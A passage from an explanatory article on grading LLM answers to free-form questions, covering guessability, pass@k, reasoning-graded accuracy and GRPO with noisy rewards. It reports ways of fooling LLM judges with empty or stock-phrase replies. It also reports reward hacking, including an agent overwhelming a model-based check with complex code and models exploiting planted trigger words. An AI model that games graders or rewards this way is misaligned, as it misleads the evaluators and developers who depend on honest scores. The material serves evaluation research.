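*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) combines free text with other changes, because some exam questions don't work without their options. If the options are combinations of numbered statements, the model has to list the true statements. If one option is that two others are both correct, the researchers remove it and let the model select several answers. All the changes together cover 68% of the original questions.

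### Questions with several correct answers

Suppose a test asks for a country that borders Switzerland and gives "France" as the reference. A matcher that follows its instructions will reject "Austria", even though it is also correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) discusses such gaps in references, which can also make a model lose credit for a correct answer that is less precise than the reference. Averaging the marks of several matchers doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

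Chandak and colleagues limit their results to questions with a unique answer and recommend listing the alternative answers for other questions. The Swiss question would need five references: Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. Listing them all makes the marking fairer but guessing easier. A respondent who picks at random among about 45 European countries would be marked right 2% of the time with one reference and 11% with all five.

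Matching doesn't suit tasks such as translation, summarising or programming, which have too many good answers to list. For these, the researchers suggest using judges that follow a detailed marking scheme or, for code, running the program.

### When the matcher disagrees with the reference

A matcher may rely on its own knowledge even when instructed to use the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Each of 13 models graded two responses to a question, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. When the reference was replaced, the model should have reversed both verdicts.

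Replacing the reference answer with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 98.5% to 49.8%. A matcher that ignored the reference and always graded by the true answer would score 0%, while one that rejected every response would score 50%. Across the models, the most severe errors came from rejecting responses that agreed with the false reference, which is consistent with GPT-4o's score of nearly 50%.

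Larger models were not consistently better, but newer or reasoning models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. On SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and the reasoning version lost 14. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement agreed with the matcher's own knowledge, so the models could follow the procedure, and the larger drops came from conflict with that knowledge.

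The effect should be small on a test whose reference answers are correct and familiar to the matcher, but it could be larger for questions about recent events. For example, if someone new has taken office since the matcher was trained, the matcher may reject that person's name even though it appears in both the reference and the response.

### Fooling the matcher

A language model used as a grader may give credit to a reply that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten such replies, including a single punctuation mark and stock phrases that might open a solution, to graders that had the correct answer. The table shows how often the graders gave credit to these replies across five sets of questions, and how well they agreed with people on ordinary responses.

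| Matcher | Average credit for an empty reply | Highest credit for one reply on one set | Kappa with humans on ordinary responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the matcher, a program that printed the same stock phrase every time would have scored 91% on a set of school arithmetic problems. OpenAI's o1 also gave such answers credit 6.0% of the time on average, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so 12.4% of the time.

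The last column shows why the usual validation misses this problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on real attempts at an answer, so the problem could be found only by submitting other kinds of replies. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deliberate attacks, so their matchers could have the same weakness despite the high agreement figures.

For the retrained version, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 marked responses from earlier work. Most of the improvement came from the older data. A model trained on that data alone gave credit to only 1.1% of the empty replies. Adding the opening sentences lowered this to 0.1% and reduced the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

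Hiding the question from the matcher also helped, at least in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B stopped accepting empty replies on the school arithmetic problems. On general reasoning questions, where matchers often need the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking the matcher to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

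A respondent might also try to fool a matcher with a real but evasive answer. Khatore and colleagues had two models write ordinary answers and three altered kinds. One kind was padded with extra words, one hedged by being vague and offering several possibilities when the model was unsure, and one began with the correct answer but later contradicted it. When four matchers marked the responses right or wrong, the altered answers generally scored lower than the ordinary ones. On GPQA Diamond, hedging turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9.4% of questions.

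Hedging did better when matchers could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. For answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, hedging slightly raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, so right-or-wrong marking seems safer.

The hedging attack was weak, however. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer states that some wavelengths are one ninth as long as others. The hedged answer says they are shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, which it gives as 3, but it doesn't calculate the factor or offer several answers. A strict matcher could reasonably reject it for not stating the answer. A list such as "4, 5 or 8 metres" is a harder case. Khatore and colleagues told their matchers to be strict, whereas the instructions from Chandak and colleagues allow additional correct answers, so a careless matcher might accept the list. Requiring a single final answer,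 and telling the matcher to reject any response that gives more than one, would prevent this.

Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sometimes marked every response in a group correct when used as a matcher. Test makers can catch such a matcher by giving it answers paired with references from different questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) ran a similar check on a matcher that decided whether a written review had found a known error in a text. It paired the reviews with errors from unrelated texts, and the matcher accepted none of 298 mismatched pairs on one dataset and 3 of 300 on another.

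A matcher can also resist fixed tricks more easily than a respondent that keeps adapting. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to overwhelm a model-based check with increasingly complex code, until the researchers added another check. Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting a multiple-choice score beside the free-form one, so that a model that does well only with the matcher arouses suspicion.

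### How benchmarks write questions for matching

Some newer benchmarks avoid conversion by starting with free-form questions. SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, and BrowseComp, a 2025 test of web browsing, use questions written to have a single, short, indisputable answer that would not change over time. This reduces disputes about wording and keeps the reference answers from going out of date.

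BrowseComp, HLE-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, all use a language model to compare responses with reference answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* uses a language model as the main grader because responses would rarely match the longer reference answers exactly.

Chandak and colleagues think writing such questions may be easier and more useful than inventing better distractors. But a short, indisputable answer is often a name, a place or a date, and some of these are easy to guess.

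### Free-form questions that are easy to guess

A free-form question can be as easy to guess as a yes/no question, even though it lists no options. For example, if a question asks in which decade an Art Deco cinema opened, someone who knows only that the style flourished between the world wars will choose between the 1920s and the 1930s and be right about half the time.

Correct answers to questions about countries are rarely spread evenly across the about 195 possibilities, so a guesser can score well above the half a percent expected from picking a country at random. If the United States is correct for 20% of a benchmark's country questions, a respondent who always gives that answer will score 20%, as much as a blind guesser on a five-option test.

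A free-form benchmark therefore has no single chance rate. Suppose a fifth of the questions ask for a decade and can be guessed correctly 30% of the time, while the rest can be guessed 2% of the time. The average is 7.6%, below the 10% of a ten-option test, but almost four fifths of the correct guesses from a respondent who knew nothing would come from the decade questions. Reporting scores separately by answer type would show this difference.

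The matcher's tolerance can make guessing even easier. The 1% margin that Chandak and colleagues allow for numbers is reasonable for a length or a mass, but a matcher that applied it literally to a reference year of 1950 would accept every year from 1931 to 1969. The instructions don't require dates to be exact, though a matcher may well require it anyway. The rule that allows answers more specific than the reference can also let wrong answers through. If the reference is "dog" and the animal was a poodle, "Labrador" is wrong but satisfies the rule.

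Test makers can estimate how guessable a set of free-form questions is by telling a model only what type of answer each question requires, such as a decade or a country, and measuring how often it is right. Researchers estimate choices-only accuracy in a similar way. If the model is often right, test makers can ask for something less predictable, such as the year a cinema opened or the name of its architect. However, someone who knows the decade but not the year then gets no credit.

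A respondent who can test candidate answers can guess the right one even among thousands of possibilities, as with the widths of the garden. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that marking only the final answer makes guessing and checking a better strategy than giving up.

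## Studies that read the working behind correct short answers

Yes/no questions and questions with numerical answers don't list options, but a respondent can still guess when only a few answers are likely. To look for such guesses, researchers can grade the reasoning written before each correct answer and count how often it is sound. This would catch, for example, a student who calculates the wrong width for a garden but correctly answers no to "Is it 8 metres wide?"

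This design finds only false positives. Nobody reads the responses marked wrong, so it misses good reasoning that lost marks because the question or answer key was faulty. Such faults can be common even in carefully made tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions.

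### People reading solutions

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check models' solutions to competition problems step by step. The problems came from MATH, the olympiad collection Omni-MATH, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary school students. The reviewers rejected a solution with a correct answer if it skipped essential steps, made a logical or arithmetic error, or misunderstood a concept, but they could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer.

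One solution assumed three values of an unknown function and reached the correct answer. Another gave the sum of ∛4, ∛2 and 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847.

False positives made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems. On AIME, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a higher false positive rate than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion specialised for mathematics, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. One of its solutions gave the answer with no intermediate calculation. That is poor evidence that the model can solve the problem, but the model didn't necessarily guess. It may have remembered the answer or done some of the work without writing it down.

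Wang and colleagues also asked three models, including GPT-4o, to find the flawed solutions, and all three did badly. Most larger studies still have to use a model to read the solutions, because people are too slow.

### Inequalities: IneqMath

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, turned proof problems into questions with short answers. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems. In 96, the model must find the best possible constant in an inequality. In the other 104, it must choose from six options for the relation between two expressions: ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above".

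Both kinds of answer are easier to find than to prove. One training problem asks for the largest constant that this expression never falls below:

√(*a*² + (1 − *b*)²) + √(*b*² + (1 − *c*)²) + √(*c*² + (1 − *a*)²)

The three variables play the same role, so a natural first try is to make them equal. Setting each to ½ gives 3√2/2, the answer in the key, but a proof must still show that no other values give a smaller result. Someone comparing *a* + *b* with 2√(*ab*) for positive numbers can try 1 and 1, which makes the two expressions equal, and then 1 and 4, which gives 5 and 4. These two trials rule out every option except ≥ and "none of the above".

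Sheng and colleagues had five model-based judges grade each solution. One checked the final answer, and the other four checked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, gaps in the logic, improper rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution had to pass all five to count as correct overall.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps | Share of correct answers that held up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
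| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Average of all models tested | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

o3 scored much lower than o1 on final answers alone, but more than twice as many of o3's solutions as o1's passed every judge. A limit on response length affects the comparison because it left some models without a final answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

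Blind guessing explains only a small part of the drop. A respondent who scores 62.5% on questions with six options should have guessed about 12% of its correct answers, but the judges rejected the working behind 86% of o1's correct answers on the relation problems. Across all models, the average drop was also larger on the problems without options (42.9 points) than on the relation problems (33.5 points). The models more likely reached correct answers by trying convenient values, as described above. The judges found unjustified conclusions from examples in 59.7% of solutions on average and logical gaps in 85.0%.

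A logical gap may also mean that the model left a step out of its written solution. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, note that outsiders usually can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. If the same was true of the other OpenAI reasoning models, the IneqMath judges saw only the final solution, and a step missing there could have been in the hidden reasoning.

The judges also made mistakes. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human annotations on a separate set of problems and found that the judge for logical gaps was right 96% of the time and the judge for arithmetic only 71%. The arithmetic judge's lower accuracy matters less than it might seem, because that judge rejected only 6.8% of the test solutions. A single model asked to look for every kind of flaw agreed poorly with people, so the researchers divided the work among several judges.

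### Counting an attempt only if the reasoning holds

Many studies let a model try each problem several times and report *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

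In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts at the garden question solved it, one was a lucky guess and five were wrong. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts from the eight, and five of those choices contain no correct answer, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or 93%. If the guess doesn't count, 15 of the 70 choices contain no success and pass@4 drops to 79%.

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about RLVR. A model trained this way usually does better than its base model on a single try, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds of tries. Some researchers had concluded that the base model could already produce all the correct solutions and that training only made them more frequent. The alternative was that many of the base model's late successes were lucky guesses.

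The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. A smaller model, based on DeepSeek-R1, checked each chain of thought three times. The researchers counted a chain as correct under three separate rules, which required it to pass at least one check, at least two, or all three.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as expected, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets that the base model could mostly solve within a few tries. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

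A large *k* increases the effect of the reader's mistakes as well as the model's luck, because one wrongly approved attempt is enough for success. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 100 of its 1,024 attempts, and each reading has a 5% chance of approving such an attempt, five of them will be approved on average.

| Rule for accepting a chain of thought | Chance of accepting one bad chain | Chance of accepting at least one of 100 |
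| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of three readings approves | 14.3% | Almost 100% |
| At least two approve | 0.7% | 52% |
| All three approve | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The strict rule therefore protects much better against bad chains, and the trained model scored well under it too. But the table assumes that the three readings err independently. One model reading the same text three times may well make the same mistake each time, and then many bad chains would pass even when all three readings must approve.

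The reader may also have treated the two models differently. Its instructions listed missing steps as a flaw, so a base model that wrote brief solutions could lose credit for sound but incomplete reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked the verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems and found real errors in the base model's work. These errors support their explanation, but the check doesn't give the error rate across all solutions.

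### Whether the working produced the answer

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell a lucky answer from a remembered one. In an AIME 2024 problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Qwen2.5-32B counted the colourings that work for each number of blue corners.

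| Blue corners | Qwen2.5-32B's count | Correct count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the total of 115 is correct. Dividing it by the 256 colourings gives the correct probability, 115/256, and the model got full credit.

This could be chance, since a model that tries a problem hundreds of times will produce many wrong totals, and a study of correct answers selects the rare attempts in which the errors happen to cancel. But the model may also have seen the problem in training, remembered the answer and adjusted its counts to fit. AIME 2025 is better evidence about reasoning because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

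Sound working can mislead too, because a model that already knows or has guessed the answer may then write a valid argument for it that any reader would approve. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning written with the answer in view stated the answer earlier than reasoning written without it on 75% of problems. An early answer is therefore a warning sign, but it can't show how any particular response was produced, since the pattern didn't hold on the other quarter of problems.

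Reasoning-graded accuracy is best read as the share of responses that contain both a correct answer and a good written argument. Producing both by guessing is much harder than guessing the answer alone. The measure can still overstate or understate how often a model worked out the answer, because a model may guess and then write a valid argument, or may do the work without writing it down and then give a poor argument.

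### Lucky answers over many tries

Reading every solution takes a lot of work, so other researchers have tried to limit the effect of luck by changing how they count successes. This matters more when there are fewer possible answers. The table below shows the chance that a blind guesser succeeds at least once, calculated with the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | 1 try | 32 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
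| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 2 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Count from 1 to 10 | 10 | 10% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One of 30 values | 30 | 3.3% | 66% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| AIME answer | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 20-digit number | About 10<sup>20</sup> | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, as in the 30-value row. The untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries.

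Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which at least a fraction *τ* of the attempts are correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single try. When *τ* is 0.4, *Cover@τ* is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. When *τ* is 0.8, it falls to zero for the first model and stays at 50% for the second.

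They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of *τ*, with weight *k*(1 − *τ*)<sup>*k* − 1</sup>. When *k* is 1,024, half the weight falls on success rates below 0.07%. Pass@1024 therefore depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds, and hardly on how often.

Across five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the untrained model covered 14.9% of problems at a *τ* of 0.2 and 1.1% at 0.8. The best of the trained models covered 33.6% at 0.2 and 23.3% at 0.8.

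The threshold has to be well above the chance rate to exclude guessing. With enough attempts, a model that guesses at random will meet a threshold of *τ* = 0.2 on almost any yes/no question. Even a high threshold measures only consistency. A model that always answers 2 will pass on every problem whose answer is 2. A model that finds a brilliant solution once in 50 tries will get no credit.

Other studies avoid the problem by limiting which tests they use pass@k on or how many tries they allow. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests, because many sampled guesses would cover their few possible answers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 tries, on the grounds that more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer by luck. That limit suits AIME much better than a test with 30 possible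 answers per question, where random guessing would score 66% in 32 tries.

Pass@k at a large *k* is still useful for measuring which problems a model can solve at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@256 for this purpose, beside the score from a single try. One success in 256 tries is good evidence that the model can solve a problem if the answer is practically impossible to guess, but almost no evidence if the answer is a small count.

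### When some answers are likelier than others

The table of blind guesses makes a wide range look safer than it is, because answers, such as counts, are rarely spread evenly over it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) points out that when only the exact count earns credit, a guesser's chance of success is the probability it gives to the true count. The paper concludes that knowing the approximate size earns nothing. That is nearly true for long lists, but someone who can see that a picture contains about five birds may only have to guess between 4, 5 and 6, and will then be right a third of the time.

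AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as *SBSC* (2025) describes. Many of the problems naturally lead to something else, such as a fraction, and the examiners add a last step that turns it into a whole number. *Improving Math Problem Solving in Large Language Models Through Categorization* (2024) calls this step "answer extraction". In the octagon problem, students add the numerator and denominator of 115/256 and submit 371. A student who estimates the probability at about 0.45 can't get from there to 371, so the extra step protects against informed guesses as well as blind ones. (It occasionally adds a false positive of its own, because 171/200 would also give 371.)

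Without such a step, small numbers may be much commoner than large ones. *Benford's Law* (2013) found that the first digits of answers in physics and chemistry textbooks follow the rule of that name, under which a number starts with the digit *d* with probability

log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of numerical answers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Law and Distractors in Multiple Choice Exams* (2013) describes how a student might exploit this by choosing the option with the lowest first digit. This strategy failed on a real collection of physics questions, apparently because the first digits of the distractors followed the same distribution as those of the correct answers.

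A question without options has no distractors to hide a pattern in the correct answers. If a test's answers range from 1 to 999 and follow Benford's law, with one-, two- and three-digit answers equally common, a respondent who always answers 1 will be right 10% of the time, about 100 times the chance rate. A respondent who tries every number from 1 to 32 will succeed on 51% of the problems, compared with about 3% if all the answers were equally likely.

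The measured imbalances are smaller but still useful for guessing. On IneqMath's relation problems, always giving the most common answer scores 26.0%, against 16.7% by chance. The same strategy scores 18.0% on the whole benchmark, which implies that about nine of the 96 constants are identical. A fixed guess would therefore score about 9% on problems that seem to allow any number.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tested a similar strategy on Vietnamese school-leaving examinations, where some questions contain four true/false statements. On 18 of the examinations, giving the same four answers to every such question did better than guessing each statement independently, because true and false were not equally common.

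### FrontierMath's long answers

FrontierMath's designers tried to make its answers impossible to guess. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark's hardest tier recalls that every answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits. Across the whole benchmark, however, Epoch AI says the answers are often, but not always, whole numbers or algebraic expressions. A program grades only the final answer, not the reasoning.

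Long answers stop blind guessing, but a respondent can guess a rule and then calculate with it. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first 12,345,678,901 odd numbers. A respondent who tries 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 gets 1, 4 and 9, suspects that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and calculates 12,345,678,901². This gives the correct 21-digit answer without the respondent having proved the rule.

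Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 complete records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer. In one of these, the model made a correct conjecture from informal reasoning and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it. The researchers call this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, though the model had solved the problem fully more often than not.

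OpenAI supplied the records, which covered only some of the problems, so the study can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. It also can't give one for newer systems, because o3-mini is an early-2025 model. The study did not examine whether the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers.

Credit for a correct answer that rests on an unproved conjecture seems fair if the score is meant to measure finding correct results, because a conjecture that yields the right 20-digit number is very probably true. The same answer is a false positive if the score is meant to measure the ability to prove things. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes the second view and doubts that such benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, even when their makers have guarded against guesswork.

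### Judges who choose between two answers

The yes/no format also appears in research on how people or weaker models could supervise stronger ones. In a typical debate experiment, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who can't easily solve it decides which is right. A judge who tosses a coin would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

If judges are right on 60% of questions when they see only the two answers and on 80% after a debate, their raw accuracy has risen by a third. By the know-or-guess formula, though, the share of questions on which they know the answer has tripled, from 20% to 60%.

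Some comparisons don't need this correction. If an expert scores 95% on the same questions, the debate closes 20 points of the 35-point gap between the unaided judge and the expert, or 57%. The correction doubles both figures, to 40 and 70 points, so the percentage stays the same.

It also doubles the margin of error. With 100 questions, about 95% of judges who tossed a coin would score between 40% and 60%, so a score of 58% is weak evidence that a debate helped. A judge can also score below 50% if the model defending the wrong answer is often more persuasive.

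The unaided score matters because judges may pick up cues in the wording of the two answers, as models do in choices-only tests. Researchers can also run each debate twice, swapping the order of the speakers, so that a judge who always believes the last speaker averages exactly 50%.

Researchers sometimes also ask whether a judge's confidence shows which verdicts to trust. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that confidence cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. When judges score 80% by knowing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest, a quarter of their correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Even a perfect measure of confidence would then rank a correct verdict above a wrong one only 87.5% of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5).

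If judges wrote down their reasons, researchers could grade those reasons as in the studies of mathematics. The know-or-guess model predicts that judges who score 80% will lack a sound reason for about a quarter of their correct verdicts. A much larger share would suggest that the judges had often followed a persuasive speaker without understanding why the answer was right.

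## Training runs with guessable rewards

How much harm false positives do in training depends on how often guesses earn a reward compared with real attempts at the problem.

### How GRPO treats a lucky guess

GRPO repeats four steps for each training question.

1. The model writes a group of responses, often eight.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm gives each response an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
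4. It makes the words of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

In the earlier example, three of the eight attempts at the garden question were correct, one of them by a guess. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct response, including the guessed one, has an advantage of 1.29, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.77.

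GRPO also gives every word of a response the same advantage. *ASTERISM* (2026), which concerns questions about several images, points out that the update therefore can't distinguish an answer read off one image from an answer that combines them. In the guessed response about the garden, GRPO reinforces the coin toss as much as the sensible step before it of ruling out 8 and 10 metres.

Training still favours solving over guessing if solving earns rewards more often. Suppose a model sometimes guesses blindly and sometimes tries to solve the question, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. The last column of this table shows how many responses of each kind are needed for the expected difference between their reward rates to be twice its standard error.

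| Possible answers | Guesses that earn a reward | Lead of solving, in points | Responses of each kind needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (yes/no) | 50% | 10 | 196 |
| 4 | 25% | 35 | 14 |
| 10 | 10% | 50 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 3 |

Suppose solving a yes/no question succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 50% of the time. In a group of four solutions and four guesses, the guesses earn more rewards than the solutions 26% of the time, and the two tie another 26% of the time. Over many groups, solving's 10-point lead should still move the model towards solving, but slowly. On a harder yes/no question, where solving succeeds only 40% of the time, training moves the model towards guessing because guessing succeeds more often.

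Questions that the model can't solve at all cause a different problem. If the answer is practically impossible to guess, all eight responses get zero reward, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on training. On a four-option question, blind guessing produces at least one right and one wrong answer in 90% of groups. The rewards always go to the same option, so the model learns which option to pick on that question. If the guesses follow a cue, such as picking the longest option, it may also learn to use the cue on other questions.

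### A model of reward errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards. They describe the errors with the same formula that gave the effect of a matcher's mistakes on a score. Let *r*\* be the reward the designer intended, either 0 or 1. If the check rejects a share *x* of responses that deserve credit and accepts a share *y* of those that don't, then

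expected reward = *y* + (1 − *x* − *y*)*r*\*

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant *y*. The errors then scale the learning signal by the slope, 1 − *x* − *y*. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

Gupta and Joshi note that a lucky guess counts as an error only if *r*\* requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. Under that definition, blind guessing makes *y* equal to the chance rate, so with no false rejections the slope is 0.75 for four options and 0.5 for a yes/no question.

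This may understate the damage, because the formula assumes that every undeserving response has the same chance of credit. A student who drops a minus sign and answers 8 metres never gets credit, while a blind guesser gets it a quarter of the time. For a model whose solutions succeed 60% of the time, the slope predicts that solving will lead guessing by 45 percentage points with four options and by 30 on a yes/no question. Those figures assume that failed solutions earn credit as often as blind guesses. If failed solutions always end in a wrong answer, the leads are only 35 and 10 points, as in the table above.

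The formula also assumes that errors don't depend on what the response contains. Guessing breaks this assumption too, since on any one question the same guess either always earns a reward or never does.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

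The slope doesn't fully predict the outcome. It was 0.2 in that experiment, yet Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a slope of 0.4, with only 30% of the rewards reversed. False positives also do more harm than false rejections. In a programming experiment with a slope of 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% without errors.

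An error in the check is more dangerous if the model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors. When the check also rewarded any response containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When it rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

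A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because it offered too little advantage over doing the arithmetic. A blind guess on a yes/no question is also right half the time. By this reasoning, a model should learn to guess mainly on questions where its real attempts usually fail.

Some grading errors raise the training reward without teaching the model anything harmful. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has tests that accept some wrong programs. In a study by Zhang, accepting these programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

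An average error rate can also hide where the errors are concentrated. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in that collection removed about half of the undeserved credit. Reward from guessing could be concentrated in the same way. If a tenth of a training set consists of yes/no questions and the rest is impossible to guess, blind guessing earns only 5% of the available reward overall, but all of it comes from the yes/no questions.

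### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can try to allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward *R* with

(*R* − *y*) / (1 − *x* − *y*)

which on average equals the intended reward. For blind guessing among four options, *y* is 0.25 and *x* is 0, so a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3, as under the examiners' correction for guessing.

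The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same whether right and wrong answers score 1 and 0 or 1 and −1/3. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected value in the update instead of the advantage.

Their forward correction needs only the rate of false rejections, *x*. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by *x* and for a rejected response by *x* − 1. If there are no false rejections, these weights are 0 and −1, so training only makes wrong answers less likely. A lucky guess gets no direct boost, but it also avoids the penalty. On the yes/no question from the table above, guesses are penalized 50% of the time and attempts to solve it 40%, so solving still has a 10-point lead. Neither correction separates lucky right answers from the rest.

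Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on mathematics problems, where the checking program sometimes rejected correct answers. A small language model re-examined a sample of the rejections to estimate *x*. Across four models, average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the uncorrected program.

They also simulated errors whose rate depended on the answer format. Training without a correction lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with either correction raised it above 31%. The methods can therefore tolerate some departures from their assumptions. But Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained wrong answers typical of the model, even with the true error rates. Nobody had tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

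### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with their answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse.

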